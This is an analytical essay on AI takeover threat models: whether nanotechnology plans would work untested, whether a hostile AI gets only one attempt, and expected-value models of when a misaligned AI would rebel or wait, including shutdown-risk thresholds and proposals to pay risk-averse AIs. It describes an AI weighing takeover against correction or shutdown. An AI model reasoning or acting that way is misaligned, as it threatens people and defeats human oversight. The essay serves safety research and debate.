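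Drexler agrees that the route probably starts with proteins. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, he also points out that a builder could work with atomic precision by joining larger pieces that ordinary chemists had already made, rather than picking up individual atoms. This answers part of the worry about 1,300 separate steps.

These are good reasons to believe such machines can exist, but a ribosome can build only what its instructions describe, and someone still has to get those instructions right. Drexler's *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, a version of the same essay, calls the physical principles straightforward but says the "chain of required developments remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices after the proteins. An engineer would normally test each generation before designing the next.

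Experts haven't agreed on the feasibility either, according to Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that looked into the subject and found very little academic work directly on it. Drexler often cites a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, whose recommendations he considers favourable. That committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds such systems would reach or their error rates, which are needed for the multiplication rule, and it recommended experiments to find out.

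### One plan, two answers

The table puts invented numbers on the five requirements anyway. The sceptic's numbers roughly match the physicist's remarks, and the optimist's are what someone with Yudkowsky's expectations might choose.

| Requirement | Closest thing with a record | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody becomes suspicious | AI already passes for human in short exchanges | 95% | 99% |
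| Proteins form a working factory | AI-designed proteins that stick to one target | 22% | 90% |
| The factory builds a better one | 18 carbon atoms placed in a laboratory | 90% | 95% |
| The machines affect the body as intended | None for machines of this kind | 22% | 90% |
| They work everywhere before anyone responds | None | 22% | 90% |
| All five | | 0.9% | 69% |

No row has a proven component that does the whole job, or a simulation validated for it. The persuasion row comes closest. Scientists have some data on how proteins bind and validated models of their shape, but nothing comparable for a whole factory. The sceptic's 90 percent estimate for the better factory looks generous compared with the laboratory record, and reflects only the physicist's view that the AI could tolerate mistakes there.

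The sceptic's answer also depends on treating the steps as independent. The three steps given 22 percent probably all depend on how well a superintelligence can model complicated systems. Suppose there is a one in four chance that it can do this extremely well. If it can, each of the three steps has an 80 percent chance of success, and if it can't, each has about 3 percent. The average for each step is still 22 percent, but the plan's chance of success rises from 0.9 to 11 percent. The physicist's "more than 99 percent" is therefore too confident, even for someone who accepts all of the physicist's verdicts.

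The optimist's figure of 90 percent for a protein factory is far above the 49 percent success rate of Claude's first-choice proteins, which only had to stick to a target. A much better AI would surely do better, but nobody knows how much better, or how much harder a factory is.

In a 2023 discussion with a physicist, one commenter guessed that a million superintelligences would have about a 50 percent chance of inventing some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years. The commenter admitted making the number up and said the physicist seemed to be doing the same.

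A precise probability for this plan mostly reflects how well the person giving it expects a superintelligence to predict things that nobody has measured. Fixing that would take measurements rather than more steps or cleverer formulas. Useful measurements would include how often designed proteins can assemble into a device with several moving parts, and how the failure rate of mechanosynthesis changes as structures grow.

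### A checklist for any plan

1. Write down what has to go right, and cross out any step that the planner could skip or replace.
2. For each step, ask who has used these parts before and whether the conditions were the same. If the only evidence is a simulation, ask what measurements anyone has compared it with.
3. Estimate each step as if all the earlier ones had worked, and think about what those successes would reveal about the planner.
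4. Split one step in half and estimate it again. If the total changes much, the numbers are too cautious or too generous.
5. For every backup, name a single mistake that would defeat both it and the original.
6. For every margin, name the quantity it covers, and check whether too much would be as bad as too little.
7. Ask who or what would notice a failure, and whether there would still be time and means to fix it.
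8. Count an alternative route only if it stays open after the first one fails.
9. If the estimate describes a mature system, look for the record of first attempts at something similar and move towards it.
10. Do the calculation with the lowest and the highest figures you could defend. If the answers are as far apart as 1 and 69 percent, find out which step causes most of the gap and what measurement would narrow it.

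## Whether a dangerous plan would have to do without experiments

People who argue about nanotechnology usually assume that a hostile AI would get one attempt and no practice. If it could practise, or could use a plan that needs no new machine, the low chance that an untested machine would work would protect people much less.

### The case for one attempt

An AI needs people and equipment to experiment, and those people may notice what they are working on. *Making Nanobots* adds that the AI couldn't learn much from unrelated projects, because most of what it needs to know is specific to nanomachines. If it then tried to take power and failed, people would know its goal and could switch it off.

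The essay argues that until an AI can replace the people who make its chips and run its power stations, it can usefully keep doing safe work for them, even if its final goal is terrible. That would give researchers time to study and correct it, but people could waste that time. Some in AI safety think that whoever builds the first superintelligence should have it do something drastic to stop everyone else from building one, such as destroying the world's AI chips with nanobots. The essay warns that someone who believed this might give the AI whatever physical help it asked for, before knowing whether it was safe.

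Zarncke, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks an AI would have to get things right the first time, just as people would. In Zarncke's view, it would need many experiments to learn about physics, and it couldn't fully trust its training data, because people might have left things out or made them up.

All this assumes that people would respond well to a failed takeover. One commenter under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay by Yudkowsky, is very sceptical that a failure would lead to any lasting protection against the next attempt. Switching off one AI doesn't stop another company from building a similar one, so there might be many attempts even if each AI gets only one.

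### Experiments as ordinary work

An AI with a dangerous plan may be able to use experiments that people arrange for other reasons. GPT-5 has already directed a protein laboratory whose staff wanted it to succeed. CBN Nano Technologies is learning to place atoms because it hopes to sell the technology. If AIs come to do much of this research for their owners, people will pay for many of the measurements that the plan would otherwise lack.

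*Making Nanobots* accepts that such research could weaken its argument. But people would also learn from the research, and could prepare defences once they knew what the machines could do.

Ordinary research would also leave part of the plan untested. A company might test a molecular bearing for a medical device, but it has no reason to test whether a million such devices could disable an army. A part that works in one job can also fail in another, as Ariane 5's guidance unit did.

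How much warning people would get depends on how fast the AI's research goes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. The journalist Jakub Kraus, reviewing their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), agrees that the methods they describe could save a great deal of time. But he thinks self-copying factories might still be hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

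### Plans that need no invention

A takeover might not require a superintelligence or any new technology. Suppose a company trains an AI for a year, using 10³⁰ computer operations, and the AI can do the work of a skilled person. If each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computers that trained the AI could run more than 300 million copies at once. If people had put such AIs in charge of factories, robots and weapons, the AIs could use equipment that already worked.

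The AIs would still have to act together. Copies of one AI might share a goal, but AIs from rival companies might not, and some could side with people. Kraus points out that billions of capable AI agents might already exist when the first superintelligence arrives, and that they might obstruct it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to keep most of them from joining the superintelligence.

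In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people may be able to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over alone. But they might need other powerful AIs to do this, for example to defend computers against a superintelligent hacker. Those AIs could take over if they joined forces with the one they were supposed to stop.

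He also considers AIs that each seize some power without any common plan. People may not be able to cope if this happens over a few days, but if the incidents are six months apart, they have time to deal with one before the next begins.

Some writers expect people to lose control without any AI attacking them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that replace human managers with AI because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors. Eventually, switching the AIs off would be like switching off the power grid, and an army that gave them up would be outmatched. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen even if no AIs coordinated to seek power. Companies and governments would have tried out each step in normal use and kept whatever worked, so no plan would have to succeed on its first attempt.

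*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls these forecasts rather unlikely, partly because they leave out people who would challenge the AIs. Slow change gives people time to object, but objecting may not be enough if every company and country that stops using AI loses to one that doesn't.

*Making Nanobots* has a better answer to plans for a sudden attack with existing technology. The AI would still need people to keep its hardware running, so it would have to wait until robots could do that work, which could take years even in fast forecasts of industrial growth. People would be building the robots, so they would see them and could decide to build fewer or keep some essential jobs for themselves.

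### Acting now or waiting

An AI that can choose its moment has to compare an attempt with its best alternative. Let S be how much it values success, F how much it values a failed attempt, and W how much it values the best thing it could do instead. If the attempt has a chance p of success, the AI does better by trying when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > W

which means that p has to be greater than (W − F) / (S − F).

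The poor odds of an untested plan deter some AIs and not others. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth 0. An AI that mostly wants to prove theorems might get 95 from carrying on with its job, so it would need a better than 95 percent chance of success to try the plan. An AI that wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips might get only 1 from its job, so a 2 percent chance would be enough. If failure were worth −100 to the second AI, it would need a better than 50.5 percent chance.

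Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in a 2025 essay, with an employee who considers stealing $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but her decision also depends on how much she likes her job, how much she minds lying, and how she feels about life on the run. Companies could make an AI less likely to rebel by changing what it values or what it can do. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting a takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed, in which case fear of failure hardly matters.

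Saklakov (2026) makes that assumption explicitly in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. The AI in the model earns a reward r at each step, values each future step 99 percent as much as the one before, and has a 1 percent chance per step of being shut down. Cooperation is worth about 50r. Taking over is worth 99r minus what the AI loses in the fight, so it attacks unless those losses would exceed about 49r.

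But a takeover attempt can fail. If failure leaves the AI with nothing and the fight itself has no cost, Saklakov's figures give these thresholds:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Chance of success the AI would need |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |

An AI that expects people to shut it down soon has little to lose, so it should accept much worse odds of success. In Saklakov's model, the AI either attacks at once or never does, because its situation doesn't change while it waits, but a real AI might expect better odds later.

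*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a forum post, discusses what an AI would risk by waiting. Further training might change its goals, or its developers might replace it. Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success today and would have a 90 percent chance in two years. If the AI has a 50 percent chance each year of surviving with its goals intact, waiting gives it a 22.5 percent chance of success, so it should wait. If that yearly chance is only 20 percent, waiting gives it a 3.6 percent chance of success, so it should try now.

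The post concludes that the first serious attempt might come from a weaker AI than most people imagine. One commenter doubts that such an AI would weigh its options so carefully. Another expects any AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of success to be fairly rational. A third thinks AIs would usually consider less risky ways of getting what they want before a violent takeover.

If new technology does need experiments, an AI that understands this has a reason to wait for other people's research to supply the results. Waiting would delay its attempt but make it more likely to work.

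Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AIs not to rebel. An AI that values every dollar equally and has an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe. So Forethought suggests training AIs to care much less about each extra dollar, for example with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to this AI than $1,000. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance of a successful rebellion and a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise to pay. It will cooperate for about $394. If it sees only a 10 percent chance of success, $22 is enough.

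No payment will work if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could then help align the stronger ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts that a deal with an AI determined to preserve itself would last only until the AI could take over.

Some people would rather catch an AI in an early attempt, because the evidence might persuade governments to act. In the *Risk-Averse AIs* discussion on LessWrong, a defender of the proposal objects that probably only an attempt that got quite far would convince people, and such an attempt is also more likely to succeed.

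### The first critical try for people

Yudkowsky applies the problem of first attempts to people. *AGI Ruin* says that people must align a superintelligence, meaning give it goals that are safe for humans, on the "first critical try". In his 2026 essay, he writes that people can learn from earlier AIs but may not learn enough, and that a big enough mistake would leave nobody to correct it.

One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years. In November 1982 engineers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that aimed its antenna, so they could never send it a correction. A second example is Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel vapour had probably leaked through a valve during the eleven-month flight and then exploded. The engineers knew the relevant laws of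 physics, had experience from earlier probes and had tested what they could on the ground.

Testing weak AIs may be misleading for another reason. Yudkowsky compares it to testing whether you can trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which a clever thief would return.

Kraus replies that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect such a sharp break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that could kill everyone. If AIs improve gradually, what people learn from each generation may carry over to the next. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising where mistakes do less harm. Several commenters under Yudkowsky's essay think that the real disagreement is about how much people would learn from such practice, and that the essay doesn't settle it.

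Yudkowsky's example of Mars Observer also gives a reason to doubt that an AI could build a nanofactory from known physics and old data. A commenter asks whether a hostile AI's first takeover attempt would probably fail too. Another replies that a war gives both sides one chance, and one of them usually wins. In 1940 France's defences failed on their first real test, but Germany's plan of attack also had only one chance, and it worked. An AI wouldn't need a perfect plan if people defended themselves badly.

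The two claims can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose people fail to align the first superintelligence with probability f, an AI they have failed to align always tries to take over, and its attempt also fails with probability f. The chance of a takeover is then

f × (1 − f)

This peaks at 25 percent, when f is one half. If first attempts fail 80 percent of the time for both sides, it is 16 percent.

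Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, according to Kraus. For a single AI to pose that much risk, people would have to fail to align it at least 99.5 percent of the time, and its takeover would have to succeed at least 99.5 percent of the time. Someone who expects people to fail at alignment 10 percent of the time and an AI to fail at takeover 90 percent of the time gets a risk of 1 percent, but they also expect very different failure rates from the two sides.

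Either view can be consistent, but it needs a reason for the difference. Yudkowsky's reason is that a superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes than people. It could also choose when to act and drop any plan beyond its ability, while companies in a race may launch an AI before they understand it. His opponents can answer that people can practise alignment openly on weaker AIs, but an AI can't rehearse a takeover. The AI has its own version of the ten-dollar problem, because people's reaction to a small incident may not show how they would react to an attempt to overthrow them.

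People would also have to succeed with every later superintelligence, because a takeover has to succeed only once. If 20 hostile AIs each made an independent attempt with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 percent. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chances, the overall chance would be less than 10 percent.
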